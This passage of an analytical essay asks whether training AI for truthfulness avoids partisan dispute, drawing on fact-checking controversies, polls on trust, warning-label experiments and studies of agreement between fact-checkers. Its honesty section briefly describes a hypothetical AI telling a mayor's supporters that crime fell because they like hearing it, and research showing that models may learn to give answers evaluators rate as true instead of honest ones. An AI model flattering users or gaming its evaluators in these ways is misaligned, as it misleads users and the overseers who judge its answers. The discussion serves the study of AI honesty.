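# Partisan disputes over fact-checking, and whether AI truthfulness can rest on agreed facts

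## The argument from agreed facts and four ways a fact-check can be disputed

Fact-checkers are mostly journalistic organisations. They pick a public claim, such as a politician's statement or a widely shared post, investigate whether it is true, and publish a verdict such as true, half true or false. These verdicts have become a partisan matter, especially in the United States, with one side accusing the fact-checkers of working for the other.

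AI developers have a job similar to that of fact-checkers. Their chatbots answer factual questions for people of every political persuasion, and someone has to decide which answers to reward in training. Some AI safety researchers have proposed honesty or truthfulness as the standard, partly because people seem to agree more about facts than about values. Critics usually object by pointing to the disputes over fact-checking.

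### The argument and the objection

The argument from agreed facts goes like this:

1. Developers have to train an AI system toward some standard.
2. People disagree deeply about values, so a standard built from values will suit some people and offend others.
3. People disagree less about facts.
4. Honesty or truthfulness is therefore a less contested target than good values.

An early version of step 3 appears in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and called honesty "more objective than helpfulness and harmlessness", though they conceded that all three criteria are somewhat subjective. They noted that what counts as harm varies across people and cultures. They hoped that developers could do more of the honesty training without human input,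 for instance by training a model to be calibrated, so that the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

People seem to want truthful AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, no other trait reached a quarter, and no respondent asked for the opposite. By contrast, 131 people wanted human-like behaviour and 76 opposed it. But the respondents meant different things by truth. Some wanted expert consensus, others wanted all sides laid out so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular knowledge even if it was politically incorrect. On a contested claim, one that sizeable political groups answer differently, a model that satisfies those who want expert consensus may well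 annoy those who want unpopular knowledge. The survey therefore supports only the part of the argument that says people want truthfulness.

The objection grants the first two steps and attacks the third:

1. To train a system to be truthful, somebody has to settle which statements count as true.
2. Fact-checkers already do that job in public.
3. Large political groups reject their verdicts.
4. The same groups would reject an AI developer's choice of true statements, for the same reasons.
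5. Truthfulness is therefore about as contested a target as values are.

The argument depends heavily on what the groups in step 3 are rejecting. Someone who thinks a verdict is wrong may well give a pollster the same answer as someone who thinks it is right but wonders why nobody checked the other candidate. The argument also treats the hardest cases as typical when it moves from fact-checkers to AI developers. Fact-checkers look for claims that people argue about, and much of what people ask a chatbot may not be contentious.

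### Honesty, truthfulness and ground truth

Honesty and truthfulness are different targets, and the objection hits them unequally. An honest system says only what it believes, and does not try to create beliefs that it holds to be false. A truthful system says only what is true, whatever it believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, the source of the proposal for AI truthfulness standards, wrote the core of this as implications that hold for every statement S:

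- Honest: states(S) ⟹ believes(S)
- Truthful: states(S) ⟹ true(S)
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⟹ true(S)

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Honesty alone does not get there.

In an invented city, police recorded 2,000 violent offences in the year before the present mayor took office and 2,600 last year, a rise of 30%. An AI system has read only a press release that misprinted the second figure as 3,600. When a user asks, it answers that recorded violent crime rose by 80%. The system believes this, so its answer is honest, but it is not truthful because the figure is wrong. A second system has the right figures but tells the mayor's supporters that crime fell, because they like to hear it. Its answer is neither honest nor truthful.

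A tester can catch the second system without any agreement about crime. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty in language models by questioning a model once neutrally and once with a prompt that pressures it to deceive. It treats the neutral answer as the model's belief if the model answers related questions consistently. The model counts as honest if what it says under pressure matches that belief. Only a separate accuracy score compares the belief with ground truth, meaning the answers that whoever scores or trains a system treats as correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "dishonesty" for assertions that contradict a system's beliefs and "incompetence" for a failure to form accurate beliefs.

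So disputes over facts threaten truthfulness much more directly than they threaten honesty. Evans and colleagues still chose truthfulness, because it is unclear what an AI system believes, if anything, and a developer could evade an honesty rule by building a system too opaque for anyone to tell. Worse, training that rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood gives the system an incentive to believe the falsehood. Since no system can be right about everything, their working standard is to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The system that read the misprint would fail this standard if the corrected release was easy to find, and probably pass otherwise.

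Training a system to be honest still relies on someone to judge its answers. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training strategy relying only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The system may instead learn to give answers its human evaluators would rate as true. On a contested claim, that would mean taking the evaluators' side.

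### From claim to verdict

A fact-check begins with claim selection, the choice of which statements to check. Suppose a mayor's challenger says in a debate, "Violent crime is up 30% under this mayor." A fact-checker could check any of a hundred statements from the debate, but picks this one because it contains a number and many people heard it. A reporter asks the campaign for its source, pulls the police figures and calls a criminologist. An editor then decides on a verdict.

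*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) sets out a six-step scale of the kind an editor might use:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half true | Partly accurate, but omits important details or context |
| Mostly false | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts |
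| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

The top four ratings all depend on what the speaker left out and how much that matters, so fact-checkers have to use a good deal of judgement even when nobody doubts the numbers.

The fact-checker publishes the verdict along with its reasoning. If the fact-checker has an arrangement with a social media platform, the platform can also penalise posts that repeat a claim with a bad verdict, by labelling them or showing them to fewer people.

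### Four disputes over one claim

The two campaigns may disagree about the fact itself. Suppose that between the two years the police began to count threats sent by phone. A household survey of victims, meanwhile, shows no rise. The challenger trusts the police records and the mayor trusts the survey. Evidence has a fair chance of settling this dispute. If somebody recounts the earlier year under the new rule and gets 2,500 offences, the rise is 4%, not 30%.

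Other parts of the sentence are harder to check, since "under this mayor" hints that the mayor is to blame. Uscinski and Butler complained in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013) that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and assume that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that they had drawn their examples partly from organisations that do not check facts regularly or consistently, and so repeated the selection effects they were criticising. Uscinski's rejoinder, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* (2015), insisted on separating verifiable facts from predictions and from contestable claims about causes. That separation seems right, but it is a reason to narrow verdicts rather than abandon them. A fact-checker can rule on the number of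 offences without ruling on whether the mayor is to blame.

A supporter of the challenger might accept the recount and still object to this organisation announcing it. Perhaps the editor used to work for the mayor's party, or a foundation friendly to the mayor pays a third of the bills. The dispute is now over who may judge, so more crime statistics will not help. A different judge might help, or a rule that no fact-check is published until people who usually disagree with each other approve it. This is the idea behind the "bridging" used in Community Notes, the system on X in which users write corrections to posts.

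People can also dispute which claims a fact-checker chooses to check. In the same debate the mayor called the city the safest in the country, and nobody checked the claim. Suppose that over the campaign the fact-checker examines ten of the challenger's statements and two of the mayor's, and correctly finds half of each to be false. Readers see five verdicts of "false" for the challenger and one for the mayor, although the two candidates were wrong equally often among the statements checked. The tally can therefore mislead even when every verdict is right. An AI developer runs the same risk when choosing the questions used to train and test a model.

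For the dispute over framing, suppose instead that the recording rule never changed and that both campaigns accept the 30% rise. The year before the mayor took office was a lockdown year, when fewer people were out on the streets. The police had recorded 2,550 offences in the year before that, and the rise measured from that year is 2%. Two editors agree on all these figures, but one rates the claim true and the other rates it half true. The second editor thinks the claim is misleading but true, because it is likely to leave people believing that the city has become far more dangerous than it normally is.

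Evans and colleagues mostly set this problem aside. Their standard covers false statements, and they treat avoiding misleading truths as part of a broader ideal that is too vague to enforce for now. For ambiguous statements, they suggest scoring the accuracy of each reading and weighting it by how likely listeners are to adopt it. Suppose 70% of listeners take the claim to mean "the city is more dangerous than normal" (accuracy 0.2) and 30% take it as only a comparison of two years (accuracy 1). The claim then scores 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44. This method is more disciplined than relying on an editor's intuition, but it requires an estimate of how listeners interpret the claim, and the two candidates' voters may interpret it differently.

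### Disagreement about questions that have answers

None of these disputes changes how many offences the police recorded. People can disagree because they have read different things, because they trust different sources, or because one answer would lose them an election. We can infer little from such disagreement about whether the question has an answer. Disagreement among people who have all studied the same evidence carefully is a better sign that nobody knows the answer yet, though there may still be one. Someone can also object to the judge or the choice of claims without denying the verdict.

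Evans and colleagues make a similar distinction. Powerful interests want particular answers about both the effect of minimum wages on employment and evolution versus intelligent design, but the evidence is ambiguous only for minimum wages. They treat a question as settled if it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly, which is a much easier standard to meet than public agreement.

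This answers the strongest form of the objection, that there are no facts to train on, but a practical problem remains. Much of the benefit that Evans and colleagues expect from truthful AI depends on people being able to rely on what it tells them, and a correct answer does little for a user who refuses to believe it. They note that Fox News lost trust among Trump supporters after calling the 2020 election for Biden, and they think opponents of a truthfulness standard might deliberately try to undermine trust in it. The people who label training data also belong to political groups, so their labels can conflict.

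### Who would judge an AI system's statements

*Truthful AI* leaves the choice of judge open. Evans and colleagues separate certifiers, who would test a system before its release, from adjudicators, who would rule on particular statements after somebody challenged them. Either could be governmental, private or decentralised. The evaluators might be a small group of experts, a crowd like Wikipedia's editors or the traders in a prediction market (where people bet on outcomes), or AI systems working with humans. Most statements would get at most an inexpensive check that predicts the result of a full investigation. Because full investigations would be rare, they could use expert panels, or juries of ordinary people with time to learn the subject.

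They take the danger of political capture seriously and bring up the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* themselves. A party could appoint sympathetic judges, and later rulings could copy the early ones for years. To prevent this, they want rulings to rest more on evidence than on precedent and to stay open to revision. They also consider having several judging bodies, but admit that this gives a determined group more chances to capture one.

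For questions that evaluators cannot settle, Evans and colleagues propose penalising overconfidence but not the opinion itself. A system could not flatly assert that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but it could say that this seems to be so in most places and that many people read the evidence differently. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues would see it as a warning sign if any opinion were banned no matter how many caveats came with it.

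Caveats ease the problem, but somebody still has to decide which claims need one. If the evaluators went by public controversy, a campaign could get a caveat added to any police statistic simply by disputing it. They could avoid this by relying on agreement among people who have looked into the matter, but that would lead to disputes over who those people are.

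## Surveys and experiments on partisan trust in fact-checkers

The objection to AI truthfulness depends on the claim that large political groups reject fact-checkers' verdicts. Polls mostly measure what people think of the fact-checkers, so researchers have to show people a verdict to find out how they respond to it.

### Pew's question about fact-checkers

Between 19 February and 4 March 2019, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked US adults whether fact-checking by news outlets and other groups tends to "deal fairly with all sides" or to "favor one side". Walker and Gottfried (2019), in *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor one side*, reported that 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats chose "favor one side". Independents split almost evenly, but 65% of those who leaned Democratic called fact-checkers fair, compared with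 37% of those who leaned Republican.

Members of both parties viewed fact-checkers more favourably than the press in general. In the same survey, 89% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats said that news organisations favour one side. So at least 19% of Republicans called the press biased but did not say this about fact-checkers.

The 70% may include people who object to the verdicts, the choice of claims or the framing, since the question did not separate these complaints.

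Pew does not seem to have asked this question again, so it is unclear whether the gap has changed since 2019. In the closest later question, from 2020, 73% of Democrats approved of social media companies labelling elected officials' posts as inaccurate or misleading, and 71% of Republicans disapproved, according to Roll Call's *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says* (2020). But that question was about labelling by platforms, and someone who trusts fact-checkers may still not want Facebook to label a senator's posts.

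Nyhan and Reifler (2016) surveyed Americans in September 2014 for *Estimating Fact-checking's Effects*. They found that 84% had a favourable view of the "fact-checking movement", although about half were unfamiliar with it. Republicans already viewed it less favourably than Democrats.

### The break in 2017

Pew has asked about the news media for much longer, and the parties' answers have moved apart very quickly. The figures below are from *Americans' Attitudes About the News Media Deeply Divided Along Partisan Lines* (Barthel and Mitchell, 2017).

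| Share who said that | Early 2016 | March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Media criticism keeps leaders from doing things they shouldn't | Republicans 77%, Democrats 74% | Republicans 42%, Democrats 89% |
| News organisations favour one side | Republicans 84%, Democrats 64% | Republicans 87%, Democrats 53% |

On the first question, the partisan gap grew from 3 points to 47 in about a year. The press is unlikely to have changed that much in that time, but it was criticising a different leader. Earlier surveys show smaller shifts of the same kind. Republicans valued press criticism of leaders more than Democrats did under Clinton (by 18 points in 1998), Democrats valued it more under George W. Bush (by 28 points in 2005), and Republicans valued it more again in Obama's first year.

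By contrast, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the press favours one side in all twelve surveys that Pew ran between 1985 and 2017, whoever was president, though the gap varied from 8 to 34 points. Pew's question about fact-checkers is also about fairness, so the parties are unlikely to swap sides on it after an election.

The partisan gap in trust can still narrow. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) tracks the share of people with at least some trust in national news organisations. Counting independents with the party they lean towards, that share was 13 points higher among Democrats than Republicans in 2016, 28 points higher in 2017 and 43 points higher in June 2021. By September 2026 the gap had fallen to 23 points, with 73% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expressing at least some trust, and trust had risen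 in both parties over the previous year. It is unclear whether opinions of fact-checkers have recovered in the same way.

### Trust in federal agencies and control of the White House

Trust in government information has moved more violently. For AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC interviewed 1,036 adults in July and August 2026. Among other things it asked how much they trusted information about the government from federal agencies. These are the shares who trusted it at least a moderate amount:

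| | 2020 (Trump president) | 2024 (Biden president) | 2026 (Trump president) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| Independents | 35% | 37% | 41% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |

One of AP-NORC's summary slides mistakenly describes the reversal since 2024 as a change in "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust. AP-NORC's press release has the right definition.

People seem to trust the agencies more when their own party runs them, but that doesn't seem to explain all of the results. Republicans ran the agencies in both 2020 and 2026, so if nothing else mattered, each party should have given the same answers in both years. Republicans nearly did, but Democrats were 15 points less trusting in 2026. Sampling error doesn't easily explain that drop, because the margin of error for Democrats in 2026 was 6 points, which would make it about 8.5 points for the difference between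 two such polls.

Changes in the agencies themselves may explain the rest of the fall in Democrats' trust. Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders (2026), in *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them*, point out that thousands of federal employees, including many statisticians, have lost or left their jobs since Trump returned to office. The administration has also changed long-standing health advice and rescinded a scientific finding that underpinned climate policy. A Democrat who trusted the statisticians in 2020 therefore has some reason to trust the agencies less now. A new president changes who runs the agencies and sometimes what they publish, so a poll cannot cleanly separate party loyalty from judgements about the quality of the agencies' work.

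Loyalty seems to account for much of the Republican rise. The share of Republicans who said that the president's political beliefs have a lot of influence on federal information rose from 45% to 55% between 2024 and 2026, just as their trust in the agencies nearly doubled. Many of them apparently trust the agencies because of who influences them, not because they think the agencies are neutral. Their trust is also lukewarm. Only 9% of Republicans trusted agencies a great deal or quite a bit in 2026, against 8% in 2024, while the Democratic share fell from 30% to 12%. Across all adults, this high trust fell from 18% to 11%, the largest drop for any of 15 sources, according to USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026). The total would have stayed about the same if the parties had simply swapped levels of trust.

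Some topics do not fit the pattern. About six in ten people in each party have little or no trust in federal information on vaccines. Only 29% of Republicans have high trust in government certifications of election results, barely more than in 2024, though state and local officials issue these certifications.

The wording of the question matters too. When the pollster SSRS (2026) asked people whether they tend to trust federal statistics, Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly. But YouGov (2026) asked about a specific number, whereas AP-NORC had asked people to rate a source. In YouGov's poll, 62% of Democrats and only 26% of Republicans thought the government underestimates the unemployment rate.

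So control of the White House explains much, but not all, of the trust in federal agencies. If an AI developer treated federal publications as ground truth, Republicans and Democrats would take turns distrusting that standard, including some figures that no administration had interfered with.

AP-NORC also asked people what divides the country. In 2026, 54% chose different beliefs about how to address major problems, and 43% chose reliance on different facts. Among Democrats, 52% chose different facts. The poll measures only opinions about the causes of division, but many people evidently do not see facts as common ground.

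### Warning labels and people who distrust fact-checkers

Cameron Martel and David Rand of MIT tested whether fact-checks still work on people who distrust the fact-checkers. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), a brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes the study. They first gave 1,000 people an eight-item questionnaire, with questions such as how often professional fact-checkers can be trusted to check the news fairly. People further to the right trusted fact-checkers less. The scores also predicted who would choose to see warning labels in a later task.

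In 2021 and 2022 Martel and Rand then ran 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Each participant saw 12 to 36 headlines, a mix of true and false ones that favoured Democrats or Republicans. A randomly chosen group saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false headlines, and a control group saw none. In ten experiments people rated how accurate the headlines were, and in the other eleven they said how likely they were to share them.

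| Reduction relative to the control group | All participants | Participants with low trust in fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in labelled false headlines | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Willingness to share them | 24.6% | 16.7% |

These percentages mean that if belief in the false headlines averaged 40 on a 100-point scale in both groups without labels, the labels would lower it to about 29 among all participants and about 35 among those with low trust. The effect on belief was therefore roughly half as large in the low-trust group. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) adds that the labels worked even on the least trusting quarter of participants, and that Martel and Rand saw no sign that the labels backfired by strengthening false beliefs.

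The sharing results are weaker evidence that anyone changed their mind, because people may avoid sharing a post marked false only to avoid looking bad. That would fit an earlier version of the analysis. In the 2023 thesis *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, Martel found that distrust weakened the effect of labels on belief but found no evidence that it weakened their effect on sharing.

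The belief results are also limited because the labels appeared only on false headlines and so were always right. The warning may have prompted some distrustful participants to look harder and spot the falsehood themselves. The experiments do not show whether those participants would also have followed a wrong label, or accepted a "half true" rating on a claim where both parties agree about the numbers.

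Nyhan and Reifler's 2014 study gives some evidence that the effect can last. In three rounds during the autumn campaign, about half their participants read articles by the fact-checker PolitiFact, while the rest read non-political press releases. After the election, typically about two weeks after the last round, the PolitiFact readers were substantially better at judging the claims. The American Press Institute, which sponsored the study, reports that these readers learned even from fact-checks that went against their political preferences.

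Openly partisan fact-checkers can also change beliefs. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, showed 216 American liberals and conservatives false headlines with a warning from a "Blue Fact-Checker", a warning from a "Red Fact-Checker" or no warning. Warnings from either side lowered belief in the headlines. Conservatives responded particularly well when the blue fact-checker rejected a claim that helped liberals, perhaps because fact-checkers are more believable when they rule against their own side. The sample was small, though, and Lee and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 1,284 participants in which fact-checks persuaded conservatives less than liberals.

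### Distrusting the judge and believing the verdict

It may seem odd to call fact-checkers biased and then believe them, but it is perfectly consistent. Imagine two readers who both give a headline a 50% chance of being true. The trusting reader thinks fact-checkers label 60% of false headlines of this kind and 5% of true ones. The distrustful reader agrees about the false headlines but thinks they also label 40% of the true ones, because they dislike the party these headlines favour. Once the label appears, the distrustful reader should put the chance that the headline is true at

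(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40

The same calculation gives 0.08 for the trusting reader. Both readers have moved towards the verdict, the trusting one by 42 points and the other by 10. A reader would have to think the labels were no better than chance to ignore them.

Martel and Rand suggest that some people may trust fact-checkers' skills while distrusting how they choose what to check. These people can still treat each label as good evidence about the headline it is attached to.

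People also seem to trust particular fact-checks more than they trust fact-checkers in general. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Trump supporters gave the fact-checks they saw an average trust rating of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Biden supporters gave them 0.64. The difference is real but much smaller than the gap in Pew's poll, even allowing for the different scales. The two groups combined trusted notes that explained why a post was misleading (0.63) more than expert flags that gave no explanation (0.59).

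In two Chilean experiments with 1,472 participants, reported in *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking*, fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but also made them trust the news less and see the media as more biased, especially when the correction debunked something that suited their politics. Politics may not fully explain the loss of trust. PsyPost describes a study in which people distrusted journalists who corrected false marketing claims about products more than journalists who confirmed true ones. Fact-checkers who mostly correct false claims may therefore lose trust even when they are right.

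Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022) review several experiments in which correcting Trump's false claims, for example about crime, made his supporters' beliefs more accurate without reducing their support for him.

These findings weaken the objection to AI truthfulness, because distrust of a fact-checker is poor evidence that people reject its conclusions. Trust still matters, since distrustful people responded only about half as strongly. Trust in AI chatbots is low. In AP-NORC's 2026 survey, only 7% of adults had high trust in them for information about the government, the lowest share for any source, and 71% had little or none.

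### Loyalty or experience

Some of the distrust in polls may be a show of party loyalty. A Republican who has heard party leaders attack fact-checkers may call them biased without fully believing it. Martel and Rand list this "expressive responding" among their possible explanations. Researchers can test for it on factual questions by paying respondents for correct answers, but they can't do this when the question is whether fact-checkers are fair, because there is no agreed answer.

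The other possibility is that people distrust fact-checkers because they have seen them make mistakes. Martel and Rand found that Republicans who knew more about how news is produced, reasoned more analytically and had better web skills distrusted fact-checkers more than other Republicans did. These traits made no difference among Democrats. Well-informed Republicans hear more of their leaders' attacks on fact-checkers, which would fit the loyalty explanation. But they are also more likely to have seen and remembered a bad verdict or a lopsided choice of claims. If that is why they distrust fact-checkers, their distrust is at least partly reasonable, and calling it partisanship would be unfair.

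An AI developer can respond to distrust that comes from errors by making fewer of them, correcting them openly and showing the evidence. In AP-NORC's survey, 71% of adults said it was very or extremely important that factual information come with an explanation of how it was gathered. Better accuracy would do much less to persuade people who distrust a system because their party tells them to, though the label experiments suggest that even they may believe many of its answers.

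## How often fact-checking organisations agree with one another

If fact-checking organisations often contradicted one another, even people with no party loyalty would have reason to distrust them. Their verdicts would also make poor ground truth for an AI system, because the answer counted as correct would depend on which organisation the developer chose. Researchers can measure how often organisations agree by comparing verdicts on claims that two of them have both checked.

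### Three comparisons

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared how PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker rated statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. The Fact Checker gives false claims one to four "Pinocchios". Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a website that specialises in internet rumours. They used software to find pairs of fact-checks with similar wording, then read the pairs that had different ratings. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, searched the Post's database of Donald Trump's false or misleading claims for statements he made as president that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse.

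| | Lim | Lee and colleagues | Markowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact's fact-checks | 1,178 | 10,710 | 513 |
| The other organisation's | 325 (Post) | 11,639 (Snopes) | 30,573 (Post) |
| Claims that both checked | 77 | 749 | 397 |
| Share of PolitiFact's claims that the other also checked | 6.5% | 6.7% | 77.4% |
| Agreement on ratings | 49 the same (64%), 22 more close | 521 the same (70%) | Correlation of 0.45 on 109 statements |

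Lim wrote that fact-checkers disagree more often than one might suppose, while Lee and colleagues reported only one real conflict in 749 claims. Yet in both studies the organisations gave identical ratings about two-thirds of the time, and the researchers differ mainly in how they interpret the remaining third. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of five Brazilian fact-checkers during the 2022 election, in which the rate of identical ratings was similar, at 68% (97 of 142).

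### Near misses and opposite verdicts

If near misses count as agreement, Lim's figure rises from 64% to 92% (71 of 77). The counting method can also make agreement look lower. In a 2017 draft of the study, Lim reported that 14 of 70 shared statements had received "completely opposite" ratings, and news sites ran headlines about fact-checkers who couldn't agree on what is true. The journalism institute Poynter (2017) found no claim in the underlying table that one organisation had called true and the other false. Lim had converted both rating systems to five-point scales and then split them in half, which put PolitiFact's "half true" and the Post's three Pinocchios on opposite sides even though they are adjacent ratings.

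Michelle Amazeen had used a much more lenient measure in studies of television ads from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns, treating all grades of inaccuracy as the same verdict, and found much higher consistency. Amazeen told Poynter that she did this because fact-checkers' grades do not match, and one Pinocchio does not consistently correspond to "mostly true". PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, similarly said that two Pinocchios could mean either "half true" or "mostly false".

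But agreement is easy when verdicts are sorted into only two groups, because fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look wrong. Lee and colleagues found that only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts were true or mostly true. If two organisations each independently put a random 11% of claims in that group, they would still agree on about 80% of claims (0.89² + 0.11²).

### Correcting for chance

Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to deal with this problem. If p_o is the share of claims on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each rating, then

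κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Take two invented fact-checkers who have both rated the same 100 claims:

| | B says false | B says true |
|---|---|---|
| A says false | 84 | 6 |
| A says true | 6 | 4 |

Suppose two fact-checking organisations rate the same 100 claims as true or false and agree on 88 of them. If each calls 90% of the claims false, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. If each had instead called half the claims false, and they had agreed on 44 false claims and 44 true ones, chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.76, even though they still agreed on 88 claims.

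Kappa can also mislead, because when nearly all the ratings fall in one or two categories, a few disagreements can reduce it to zero or below. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of summaries of court judgments, two annotators gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. It therefore makes sense to report kappa and percentage agreement together.

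The abstract of Lim's draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave a kappa of 0.52 and called this much lower than social scientists accept when they code data. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, gives 0.47 for the published version. Both count as "moderate" on the usual scale, which *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) sets out. A kappa of 0.47 with 64% agreement implies a chance agreement of about 32%, so PolitiFact and the Post agreed about twice as often as chance would predict.

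Plain kappa counts ratings one step apart as complete disagreement, so it understates how closely these two agree. The 92% figure overstates it, because two people picking ratings at random from a five-point scale would be within one step of each other 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible pairs).

Other professionals do no better at agreeing with one another. The Washington Stand reports that the three fact-checkers in Allen, Arechar and colleagues' *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021) all agreed on only 49.3% of 207 articles, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.38. Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026) cites 59.3% agreement among three fact-checkers on posts that users had sent to the chatbot Grok. In *NewsBench* (2026), subject experts judging whether claims in AI-written news answers were factual reached 0.39 on a measure similar to kappa. Checking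 claims seems to be hard for everyone, so low agreement is not a failing particular to PolitiFact or the Post.

### One contradiction in 749 claims

Lee and colleagues got from 228 different ratings to one contradiction by sorting the 228 pairs according to why the ratings differed.

| Reason | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has finer labels, such as "miscaptioned" or "satire" | 98 |
| The two organisations focused on different things | 59 |
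| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes checked earlier and found the claim unproven | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

It seems fair to set aside the 98 pairs with finer labels. Timing is also a reasonable explanation for differing ratings. Snopes rated as "unproven" a claim that the rapper DMX received a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack, and PolitiFact rated the same claim false three days later.

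The 57 mismatched pairs should not have been in the sample. In one, Snopes had checked whether five people died in the Capitol riot and PolitiFact had checked whether only one did. When Lee and colleagues tested the matching software on Lim's hand-labelled data, a quarter of the pairs it matched were wrong. They read only the pairs in the sample that had different ratings, so the 521 pairs counted as agreement probably include mismatches too.

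The 59 differences in focus are harder to explain away. Both organisations checked a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise, and both found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim false, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because a spending bill had increased the budgets for lawmakers' offices. The editors agreed on the facts but disagreed about how much credit the claim deserved for being slightly true. A reader comparing the two websites would call that a small disagreement.

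Adding these 59 to the one real contradiction gives 60 disagreements among the 692 pairs left after removing the known mismatches, or about 9%. If a quarter of the 521 agreeing pairs are also mismatches, the figure rises to 11%. The two organisations therefore differed in substance on about one claim in ten, but hardly ever over the evidence. Even the single contradiction arose because they read one word differently. Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and be deported. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact took it to include any American.

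The near-complete agreement in Markowitz and colleagues is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Post's database contains only false and misleading claims, and the main comparison left out everything PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, so both organisations had faulted every statement that appeared on both lists. If the Post's staff had checked a statement and found it accurate, it would be missing from the database, and Markowitz and colleagues would have counted it as a difference in selection rather than as a disagreement. This may have happened with some of the statements PolitiFact rated "half true", since 35% of them were missing from the database, compared with about 20% of those with worse ratings.

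They also ran two fairer tests. Only one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true appeared in the Post's database, although they searched only for verbatim matches. They then looked for the claims from 100 random PolitiFact fact-checks at Snopes and FactCheck.org. They found 21 at one or both, with no disagreement about whether the claim was true. That is encouraging, but finding no disagreements in a sample of 21 is still compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 13%.

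### Why Lim found little overlap and Markowitz found much

Lim reported that only one statement in ten had been checked by both organisations, while Markowitz and colleagues found 77.4% of PolitiFact's statements in the Post's database. Most of the gap comes from which Post fact-checks each study used. Lim used the Post's 325 ordinary fact-checks. Markowitz and colleagues used the database in which the Post tried to log every false or misleading claim Trump made during his presidency. It has 30,573 entries, so it will contain most of the Trump claims that other fact-checkers choose to check.

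The overlap rate also depends on which organisation's total it is measured against. Markowitz and colleagues searched the Post's list for PolitiFact's statements. The 397 matches are 77% of PolitiFact's statements but about 1% of the Post's entries. Lim's "one in ten" seems to count both organisations' fact-checks together (154 of 1,503). The 77 statements that both checked are 6.5% of PolitiFact's total and 24% of the Post's.

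Without a project like the Post's, fact-checking organisations usually check few of the same claims. Snopes had checked only 8 of the 100 randomly selected PolitiFact claims, and FactCheck.org had checked 21. Altuncu and colleagues collected fact-checks from 39 organisations and found that under 3% of 113,762 claims had been checked by more than one.

The agreement rates therefore describe a small and probably unusual set of claims. Several organisations tend to check the same claim when it is famous, and there may be better evidence about famous claims than about others. The studies also cannot settle complaints about which claims get checked, because they leave out every claim that only one organisation chose. A test of AI truthfulness built from PolitiFact's archive would contain very different questions from one built from Snopes's, even if the two organisations never contradicted each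 other.

### The middle of the scale

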